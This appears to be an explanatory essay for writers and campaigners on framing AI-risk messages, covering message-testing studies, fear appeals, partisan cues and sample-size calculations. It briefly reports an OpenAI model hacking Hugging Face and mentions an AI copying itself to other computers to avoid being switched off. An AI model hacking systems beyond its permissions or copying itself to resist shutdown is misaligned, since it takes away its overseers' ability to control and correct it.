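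Some researchers defend the ratings. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa* argues that judging a message to be effective helps to make it so, which would make these judgements a valid way to test messages before a campaign. Studies also often find that people who rate a message highly are more persuaded by it. But this doesn't show that the highest-rated message is the most persuasive, as an invented example makes clear:

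| | Rating of message A | Change in opinion after A | Rating of message B | Change in opinion after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Sceptical reader | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The trusting reader gives higher ratings and changes their mind more, so ratings and persuasion are correlated across people. But message B persuades both readers more, even though they both prefer message A.

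For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers asked about 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity with little power. They then showed each person one of eleven arguments and asked again. One argument was a decoy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk.

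A better test is to show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then measure their opinions. This is much easier than tracking what people do afterwards, and it seems to be a good substitute when the aim is to choose between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) draws on 317 studies and concludes that the differences between messages' effects are very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

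#### A British test, second by second

*UK Compass*, a 2026 report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, includes a larger test of messages that has the same weakness. In late 2025, 2,911 British adults listened to five short recordings in random order. The recordings called for an independent AI regulator, payment for creators whose work trains AI, a say for workers, safeguards against runaway AI, and innovation under clear rules. Listeners used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how persuasive they found each message as it played, then rated it again when it finished.

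The recording about runaway AI had the lowest score at the start (53.9) and at the end (66.1). When listeners rated the messages again, it ranked above the one about innovation, which came last with 67.1. The one about copyright came first with 75.4. A campaigner with a ten-second advertisement and one with a full-page article could reasonably draw different conclusions about long-term risks from these results.

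The recordings also differed in much more than the risk they described. The copyright message called the use of creators' work "robbery", and scores rose by nearly 12 points in the eight seconds around that word. *UK Compass* concludes that messages do best when they name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. A message about runaway AI that named all three might have scored better, so the test cannot show that the subject was the problem.

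Low slider scores are also hard to interpret. When the workers' message described corporations replacing British staff, scores in two groups of listeners fell below the neutral point of 50. *UK Compass* attributes this to dislike of the corporations' plans rather than of the message. Listeners might also have moved the slider down during the message about losing control of AI because they disliked that prospect, but the report treats that message's low scores as a failure.

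Its focus groups are more useful for learning what readers will object to. One participant said that you could just pull the plug on a dangerous AI system, and another compared the warnings to the scare about computers failing in the year 2000. An article about loss of control should therefore explain early why a system might be hard to switch off, for example because it has copied itself to other computers or a hospital depends on it.

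### Warnings from experts and evidence from incidents

The 2023 extinction statement relied on the authority of its signatories. In the AI Impacts survey, however, an argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the arguments tested at raising participants' estimates of the risk. A comment under the post suggests a reason. The argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but half of the participants had started at 11 per cent or higher. A probability that experts find alarming may therefore reassure readers who had assumed a higher one.

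The survey is too small to rank the arguments with confidence, because only about 45 people saw each one. Overall, the average estimate rose by only 1.3 percentage points. 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. If the arguments had no effect and people had changed their answers at random, a gap that large between rises and falls would appear in about one in 17 surveys of this size.

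Conservatives were also unconvinced by warnings from AI company leaders, though liberals found them fairly convincing, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The research firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, and participants used dials to respond to a script about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

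For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face that summer. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, both conservatives and liberals now found a future catastrophe plausible. This makes sense, because people who distrust technology executives can still accept that an event took place.

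Focus groups cannot show how large the effect was or whether it would appear among the public. Participants can influence one another, and Engagious did not publish how many there were. The August script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a claim that AI makes people stupider, which AI users had not believed about themselves. The incident may explain most of the effect, but establishing that would require a test in which nothing else changed.

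The July participants supported the six policies that Engagious described, such as incident reporting and a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation". If this is true of the wider public, campaigners for these policies do not have to persuade people of the extinction risk first.

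#### Content and messenger in a randomised experiment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a less dramatic risk more rigorously in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups each read information from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI either helps or harms the environment. The fifth group read nothing.

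The negative text shifted beliefs about the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. Measuring only beliefs would have made the message seem far more useful to a campaign than it was. It hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist gave the information, but neither is a divisive figure, so the result is little evidence of how politicians or company heads would affect the response.

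The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI in general. They lowered their expectations for its effect on humanity by 10 points and said they would use AI less. The researchers found no such spillover from the positive text, possibly because it described energy-saving technology in buildings, while the negative text was about AI as a whole. A writer who wants to criticise data centres without turning readers against every use of AI should therefore say which systems use the energy.

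#### An hour on extinction at Harvard

A longer explanation may achieve more than a headline. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

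The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed AI largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 per cent before the talk to 56.9 per cent afterwards. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

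These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results. They may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard a different talk. The event shows that interested newcomers can listen to an hour of argument about extinction without recoiling, but it is a poor guide to how newspaper readers would respond.

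The discussion format may also have helped, because Soares could answer each objection at Harvard. In an early round of the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimate of the risk while only seven raised it. An article that includes a serious objection should also give the best reply to it, if there is one, so that readers can judge the objection instead of only learning that somebody disagrees.

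### How many people a message test needs

Most messages change opinion by a few points at best, and it takes a large sample to detect a change that small. Suppose 60 per cent of people support an AI safety law, and a campaign wants to know whether a new message would raise support to 64 per cent. It plans to show the message to one random group and nothing to another, then ask both about the law.

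Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that really exists, which they call 80 per cent power, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people required in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. Here this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2304) / 0.0016, or about 2,300 people per group and 4,600 in total.

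The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Detecting an 8-point rise would take about 560 people per group, while detecting a 2-point rise would take about 9,300. Testing six messages against one control group, to detect a 4-point rise from each, would take about 16,000 people in total. Identifying the best of the six would take even more, because the differences between them are probably smaller than 4 points.

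An organisation that tests a message by splitting an ordinary poll of 1,000 people in half can reliably detect a rise from 60 per cent only if the rise is about 8 or 9 percentage points. The message may therefore work even if the poll finds no significant difference. A significant result probably overstates the effect, because in a small sample an effect has to look large to reach significance. Campaigns that can't afford a bigger test can ask people what they found confusing or implausible, which needs far fewer participants.

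### Fear and thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues base part of their case against extinction messages on terror management theory. According to the theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people control by clinging to their existing view of the world. They infer that most people will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and they suggest that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with the subject. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

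The evidence for the theory itself has weakened. In its standard experiment, people write about their own death or a neutral subject, do something else for a few minutes, and then judge essays that praise or criticise their country. Those who wrote about death are expected to judge the patriotic essay more kindly and the critical one more harshly. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports that 21 American laboratories repeated a version of this experiment with more than 2,200 people and found little or no effect, even in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers.

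*Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five further studies that failed to find the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports another failure, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Hundreds of earlier experiments support the theory, but researchers are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. Treger and colleagues cite a recent analysis that corrected for this and other problems, after which the finding that people defend their worldview was no longer robust.

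*Registered Replication Report*, which covers 22 laboratories in 11 countries and 3,447 people, confirms the part of the theory that says researchers can prompt people to think about death. It remains doubtful that those thoughts then make people defend their beliefs. The theory also fits blunt slogans about extinction poorly, since according to Treger and colleagues, earlier researchers had concluded that subtle reminders of death worked better than blatant ones.

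People may still avoid the subject of extinction because it is unpleasant. This is a simpler claim, and the failed replications did not test it. But participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments became more concerned about catastrophe after reading about it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people cannot take in such a message.

#### What research on fear appeals adds

Health researchers have a larger body of evidence on messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined five decades of experiments on such messages, covering 127 articles and more than 27,000 people (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction the communicator wanted. The effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations,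 so about 61 per cent of people who saw the more frightening message scored above the comparison group's average.

The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which contradicts the common advice that frightening people always makes them switch off. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one. Many of the studies compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, rather than with no message. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would usually work better.

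It is also easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes to vaccines and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one study measured whether people actually did, and the frightening message made no difference there.

These findings apply only loosely to AI, since readers can do little about a runaway system except through politics. Fear seems to be useful when the message also gives readers an effective way to respond, so a campaigner who describes an AI catastrophe should give them a specific action, such as asking a legislator to vote for a named bill before a certain date, and explain how it would reduce the danger.

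### Using children's safety to win rules on other risks

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure to obtain broader rules. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks. The paper compares this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but does not present the comparison as a prediction.

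One objection to leading with a risk that isn't the organisers' main concern is that it is dishonest. A parent who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots may not know that the organisers mainly want to prevent human extinction. The parent might disagree with that aim, or support a children's law but oppose the wider powers that come with it. Philosophers who object to messages that steer people while appearing neutral would also object to this, because it gains people's support by controlling what they know about the petition's purpose.

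Campaigners can reply that coalitions always include people with different motives. A doctor and a cyclist can both campaign for cleaner air without explaining all their reasons. The harm to children is real, and a law that reduces it is worth having whatever its supporters think about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their strategy under their own names, which suggests they were not trying to hide it, though few of the parents they hope to reach will read the paper.

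The reply works when the proposed rule would be justified by children's safety alone and campaigners describe the harm accurately. It fails when the rule does little for children, when the campaign makes rare cases seem common, or when organisers conceal an aim that would change many supporters' minds. Consider an imaginary bill that requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, but consists mostly of rules on biological weapons and loss of control. A campaign leaflet could say:

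- "Sign now to protect our children from dangerous chatbots."

This is true of one part of the bill and misleading about the whole. A fairer version would be:

- "This bill would make AI companies test whether their chatbots harm children. It would also make them test for help with biological weapons and for loss of human control, which is our main reason for supporting it."

The second version is longer and would probably attract fewer signatures, but it leaves opponents nothing to expose. If a newspaper revealed the first campaign's main purpose, parents might feel used, and companies could dismiss the evidence about children as a pretext. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that opponents could portray a campaign about everyday harms as a moral panic.

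The strategy might also fail to produce the broader rules. *UK Compass* calls the focus on children a trap, because companies can accept age checks and content filters that don't affect their main business. Legislators might pass such a measure and consider AI dealt with. Even a law that required safety testing might be hard to extend to other risks, because checking how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager requires different tests and specialists from checking whether a model could help someone make a virus.

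The script that Engagious recommends avoids much of the honesty problem because listeners hear about the most severe risks before anyone asks for their support. It starts with jobs, children and privacy, moves to the real hacking incident, then describes possible catastrophes and finally sets out the rules. Writers who use it should still explain how the evidence differs between these risks, because documented harm to a child does not make extinction more likely, and the hacking incident supports only part of the argument that AI could cause extinction.

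## Keeping party signals out of the text

A phrase such as "red tape" or "Big Tech", or an example about race or policing, can act as a party cue even in a text that never mentions a party. American state legislators learned early which ways of presenting AI provoke partisan disputes, and their experience can help writers spot such cues in a draft.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position on the subject. They identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan:

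- the problem that a proposal is meant to solve, such as secrecy or racial bias
- the policy tool, meaning the kind of rule it would create
- the people who speak for and against it
- the policy area it belongs to, such as policing or insurance, which has its own lobby groups and old disputes

AI affects so many policy areas that its regulators can often choose which one to place a proposal in, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A bill on facial recognition, for example, could be about crime, schools, privacy or the government's use of computers, and the parties already disagree more about some of these than others.

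In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 of them, from 44 states, completed a survey. Party differences were small on some questions and large on others.

| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| They would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| They prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
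| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only about 2 per cent of the legislators replied, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is about 16 or 17 points. The divisions over police, weapons and formal regulation are therefore probably real, but the survey is weak evidence that the parties agreed on anything. A true gap of 20 points on ethical risks could have produced the same answers.

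The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to each. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical questions both parties ranked academics second on average.

### From bias to transparency in Idaho

In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment, which uses software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required public access to documents about the software and proof that the software was free of bias.

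At the committee hearing, supporters argued that the software could bring racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that the systems did not consider race or nationality. A witness for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers also objected, saying that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money and that worries about a "theoretical potential problem" with algorithms were holding up its reform.

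The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. Jeff Clayton, who led a trade association of bail insurers, urged the committee to require openness whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because the debate was now about how the state used computers in general.

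The committee narrowly approved the bill, and Chaney offered to amend it. The amended version kept public access but dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

This case doesn't show that "transparency" is a better word than "bias", because the rule changed along with the argument for it. Legislators may have voted for the final bill because it required less. The bill also had a powerful ally in the bail insurers. Clayton had helped to draft it, and risk assessment threatened the insurers' business because it could let more defendants go home without paying for bail.

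### Illinois and Colorado

The other cases make the role of wording look smaller still. In each one, several of the four triggers changed together.

| Law | Main problem | Rule | Policy area | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and secrecy in hiring | Tell applicants that AI will review their video interview, and get consent | Employment | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Report applicants' race to the state | Employment | Some Republicans opposed |
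| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance | Insurers test their own systems and report | Insurance | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several, including bias | Pause purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Policing and education | Republicans split |

The two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses as well as their subject. In 2021 ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve groups concerned with civil rights, consumers or economic justice supported it, and no academic testified. A year later six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from an industry association and one from the company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had strongly opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

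The 2022 law was also the stricter of the two, so Republicans did not accept it because its rules were weak. They may have objected less to limits on government agencies than to limits on businesses. The academics may have helped, or the opposition may have been badly organised. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, so they could not see which partisan disputes had killed a bill.

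Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". In Illinois, Democrats could support a duty to notify applicants as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans could support it as a way to avoid them. The agreement weakened when the legislature had to decide what came next. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, had argued that notification might do nothing about discrimination and would give employers cover to use AI. A writer who describes a bill vaguely enough to please everybody may therefore hide a disagreement that readers need to know about.

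### Whether voters had already taken sides

AI played little part in the 2024 election campaigns. To find out why parties were avoiding it, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy, or, in the control group, no statement. They then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

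The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But no statement made people more willing to sign a petition. In the control group, 45 per cent were willing. About 3 points fewer were willing among people who had read the optimistic or balanced statement, and those who still wanted to sign were more likely to choose the balanced petition. The statements often weakened people's existing beliefs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties had little to gain from campaigning on AI, because it would neither rouse their supporters nor divide the public.

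This conclusion is too strong for anyone who wants to warn people about AI, because the pessimistic statement, the closest to a warning, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The politician was also fictitious, so participants had no real leader to follow or oppose. The same words from Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders might have divided them. When 2,991 of the participants took another survey about two months later, the statements' effect on their policy preferences had disappeared.

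Another group of political scientists had found signs of division earlier. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would gain and lose from AI. People who saw it as a threat to workers favored policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and these beliefs already followed party lines. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, also describes an "emerging partisan divide" in the United States. People in their experiment generally preferred AI to moving jobs abroad, and this preference was strongest among Democrats.

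The two sets of results are compatible. Voters can hold beliefs that match their party's even if no politician has appealed to those beliefs, and a statement from an unfamiliar politician may not be enough to link them to the party.

The direction of the divide has also changed. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) dates the survey's fieldwork to November 2023. At that time, Americans who expected AI to replace workers leaned Republican, and those who expected it to help workers leaned Democratic, according to *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024). By early 2026, Annenberg found employed Democrats much more worried than employed Republicans about losing work to AI.

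*Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion with frequent automated surveys, dates one such change to December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. From then on, average support for developing AI was higher among Republicans than Democrats. Its author suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. One election is not enough to test this idea, but it would explain why the parties switched places so quickly and would mean they could switch again.

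Not every measure shows a partisan gap. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans surveyed in October 2025 considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

### What party leaders said in late 2026

By late 2026 voters no longer had to infer the parties' positions. Mentions of technology by 21 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028, including Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Kamala Harris, nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). The figures come from a count of nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases between 1 January and 15 October.

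Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the count. It covered technology in general, including bans on phones in schools, so it does not measure how often these politicians discussed AI or how many of them hate it. Mills and Curi also write that Republicans are divided, with many of the party's voters worried about AI while President Trump embraces the industry. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has been one of the loudest supporters of state regulation.

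Trump's statements on AI risk varied. In mid-September he called experts' warnings a "sick conspiracy" and rejected new safeguards (Hill, 2026, *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’*). A week later he dismissed the idea that robots would soon attack people (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). But at the end of the month he and the heads of the largest technology companies signed a safety agreement that provided for internal monitoring, independent audits and special committees on company boards (1news.az, *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*). At a rally on 14 October he said the technology could become "too 'super'" and needed watching (1news.az).

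On 19 November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". News reports differ on what he said next. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, while Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a South Korean news agency, has "globalist" instead. Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out most safety laws, including American ones, while opposing "globalist" regulation might rule out only international rules. It would be safest to check a recording before quoting the sentence.

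Trump may also have made the technology's name a party cue. On 22 September he told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). By 9 October he was calling people who said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*). His order on the new name applies only to federal agencies.

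Concern about AI still crosses party lines, even among well-known politicians and activists, so it would be misleading to say that Republicans support AI and Democrats oppose it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement against building superintelligence for now. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden.

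### Checking a draft

#### Names and labels

One way to find party cues is to swap the parties' names and reread the draft. Suppose it says that "Democrats are exploiting fears about AI, while Republicans are responding to voters' concerns". The swap makes it obvious that the verbs favor one party. If politicians in both parties have campaigned on the issue, the draft can say that instead. The test is only for unequal wording, so if only one party's leaders have blocked a bill, the text should still name that party.

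Labels for people and companies are also worth replacing. "Doomers" could become "researchers who think AI might cause human extinction", and "Big Tech" could become the names of the companies. The replacements are longer, but they also prevent mistakes. "Doomer", for example, lumps together people who want to ban advanced AI and people who only want safety tests.

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which many of them fear. In early November Trump wrote that he was "100 percent in favor" of super intelligence, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The headline "Trump backs superintelligence" would mislead readers who know the researchers' older meaning. Most writers can keep using "AI" and explain the president's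 term when they quote him.

#### The specific rule

Readers may judge "more regulation" by their general view of government. Describing the rule gives them something else to judge, such as "Companies would have to test new models for dangerous abilities and publish the results." In the survey of state legislators, 45 per cent supported compulsory risk assessments for some AI products. Support did not differ significantly between the parties, although they disagreed strongly about formal regulation in general. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups drew a similar distinction.

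Support also depends on the harm a rule addresses. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of voters wanted companies to be liable if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, compared with 43 per cent if it gave a student wrong answers. Readers of an article that mentions only "liability for AI companies" could imagine either case.

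Some specific proposals appeal to both parties. Magistro's team found support across party lines for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to Northeastern University. But the Illinois proposal to collect data on applicants' race, which was also specific, divided legislators more than the vaguer law before it. Precise wording removes disagreements that come from misunderstanding, but it can also expose real ones. Reporters should welcome both effects, even though campaigners may not.

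#### Speakers

Guides to persuasion often recommend quoting people whom both parties trust. Toscano and Stone's survey offers at most indirect evidence of who those people are, because it asked voters whether they agreed with five quotations about AI. Pope Leo's did best, with 60 per cent agreeing, followed by one from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who criticises the industry, with 44 per cent. One from the investor Marc Andreessen did worst, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing.

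However, the survey removed the speakers' names, so it tested reactions to the statements, not to the speakers. The statements also differed in how easy they were to accept. The pope asked developers to "cultivate moral discernment", which few people would argue against, while Andreessen called the spread of AI "a moral obligation". Writers can still use the method by removing the speaker's name from a quotation in a draft and checking whether the quotation contains a fact or argument. If it doesn't, it may serve mainly as a party signal.

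Scientists are a reasonable choice but not a neutral one. Eom and colleagues report that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but do not say by how much. Support for AI research was 75 per cent among people who saw science as a good guide for society and 50 per cent among those who saw it as a poor one. A scientist's warning about AI may therefore have most influence on readers who are otherwise most favourable to the technology.

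A speaker who breaks with their own party may help more. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,983 American adults on subjects other than AI policy. When participants heard someone from the other party agree with them, they felt warmer towards that party and thought the two sides were closer together. Their own opinions became significantly less polarised when someone from their own party disagreed with them, but not when someone from the other party agreed. Most of the effects faded within a month. For an article about AI safety rules aimed at Republican readers, this suggests quoting a Republican who supports the rules, provided that person knows the subject, since quoting someone only for their party label would add another party cue.

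#### A paragraph on state and federal law

Since 2025, American politicians have argued about preemption, in which a federal law stops states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. Opponents call it a gift to Big Tech, while supporters call state rules a patchwork of red tape. Such wording does not always reveal the writer's party. For example, Toscano and Stone, who surveyed mainly Republican states, accuse Republican leaders of trying to "jam" preemption into larger bills.

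An opponent of preemption might write:

- "Republicans are trying to jam through a ban on state AI laws as a gift to their Big Tech donors. If they succeed, nobody will protect families from the billionaires' dangerous experiments."

A version with fewer party cues could read:

- "Some members of Congress want a federal law that would stop states from enforcing many of their own rules on AI. Supporters say companies could follow one national standard more easily than 50 different ones. Opponents say states can act faster than Congress, and that people could lose existing protections before federal ones replace them. President Trump has asked for a national framework, but Republicans are divided, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida supports state regulation."

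The second paragraph explains the proposal before naming anyone, so readers can form a view of it first. It also leaves out the donors. A reporter who thinks donations are relevant should name the donor, the recipient and the amount, because calling something a "gift" accuses someone of a motive without evidence. In a full article, the next sentence should say which state laws the bill would override. If the article were about the Obernolte–Trahan bill, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discusses, it should also mention that one sponsor is a Republican and the other a Democrat.

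Calling preemption simply a Republican policy would also have misled readers about Republican voters. In an experiment in Toscano and Stone's survey, people learned the party of a candidate for Congress and one of the candidate's positions on AI. In the states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support among both his voters and Kamala Harris's. They had no such loss in other states. Toscano and Stone assigned the positions at random, so the difference in reactions is informative even though, as they admit, people are bad at predicting how they will vote.

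Removing every party label would go too far, because readers who are about to vote need to know who supported what. An explainer can put this information near the end, while an election guide may need to begin with it.

### Whether to accept partisan allies

Reporters and public agencies have to keep out of party politics, but campaigners can choose, and those who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about what to do. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares them to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth and then spends her spare time posting about housing policy. People would start to doubt that she believed in the asteroid. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, because it requires laws and treaties, but objects to what it calls "hobby politics", which means voicing opinions in public on immigration, feminism or the Middle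 East that don't help the main cause and put off people who disagree.

The essay advises safety organisations to stay formally nonpartisan, take no position on other issues, and recruit champions in both parties. It also says their most visible staff should keep their other causes to themselves. It draws partly on the history of climate change, arguing that activists who joined every left-wing cause confirmed what the fossil fuel industry was telling Republicans. It cautions that these steps may not be enough, because companies threatened by regulation will try to make an issue partisan anyway.

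One commenter replied that avoiding the left had already done harm, because people who worried about AI but lacked the left's suspicion of business joined AI companies and helped them race ahead. Another thought the essay was too American, pointing out that even supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly split on climate action.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (writing as garrison, 2026) disagrees. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, he argues that a partisan who adopts a popular cause gains support without damaging it. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. And when Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users of X said they disliked him but agreed. Lovely thinks Trump may be the only person who could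 get development of the most advanced AI paused, and that persuading him will take a lot of public pressure. Many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan, so Lovely would accept their help and fund groups on the right as well as the left.

Lovely's examples are about pressure on a president, while the evidence from climate change is about what voters believe, so both accounts could be right. Criticism from Democrats might force Trump to give way on AI and still make Republican voters more suspicious of the cause. That outcome could suit someone who needs a single decision within two years, but not someone who needs a law to survive several changes of government.

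The argument also depends on how popular the policy is. Large majorities support safety rules for AI, but in the AI Policy Institute's survey only a minority preferred a temporary ban to mandatory safeguards. Partisan allies may be a small risk for a campaign that wants independent testing, since most voters in both parties already support testing. A campaign for a pause has less support to rely on, so it has more to lose if Republicans come to see a pause as a Democratic idea.

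## Presenting several positions without false balance

People who disagree about AI often disagree about several things at once. One researcher may fear extinction but oppose a treaty against superintelligence because they think no government could enforce it. Another may doubt that superintelligence is near but support the same treaty as a precaution. If an article only sorts them into "worried" and "not worried", readers won't learn which of them supports the treaty.

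### Facts, forecasts, values and remedies

Disputes about facts concern what has already happened. In November 2026 the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, so few outsiders can judge how convincing the finding is. More data could settle this dispute.

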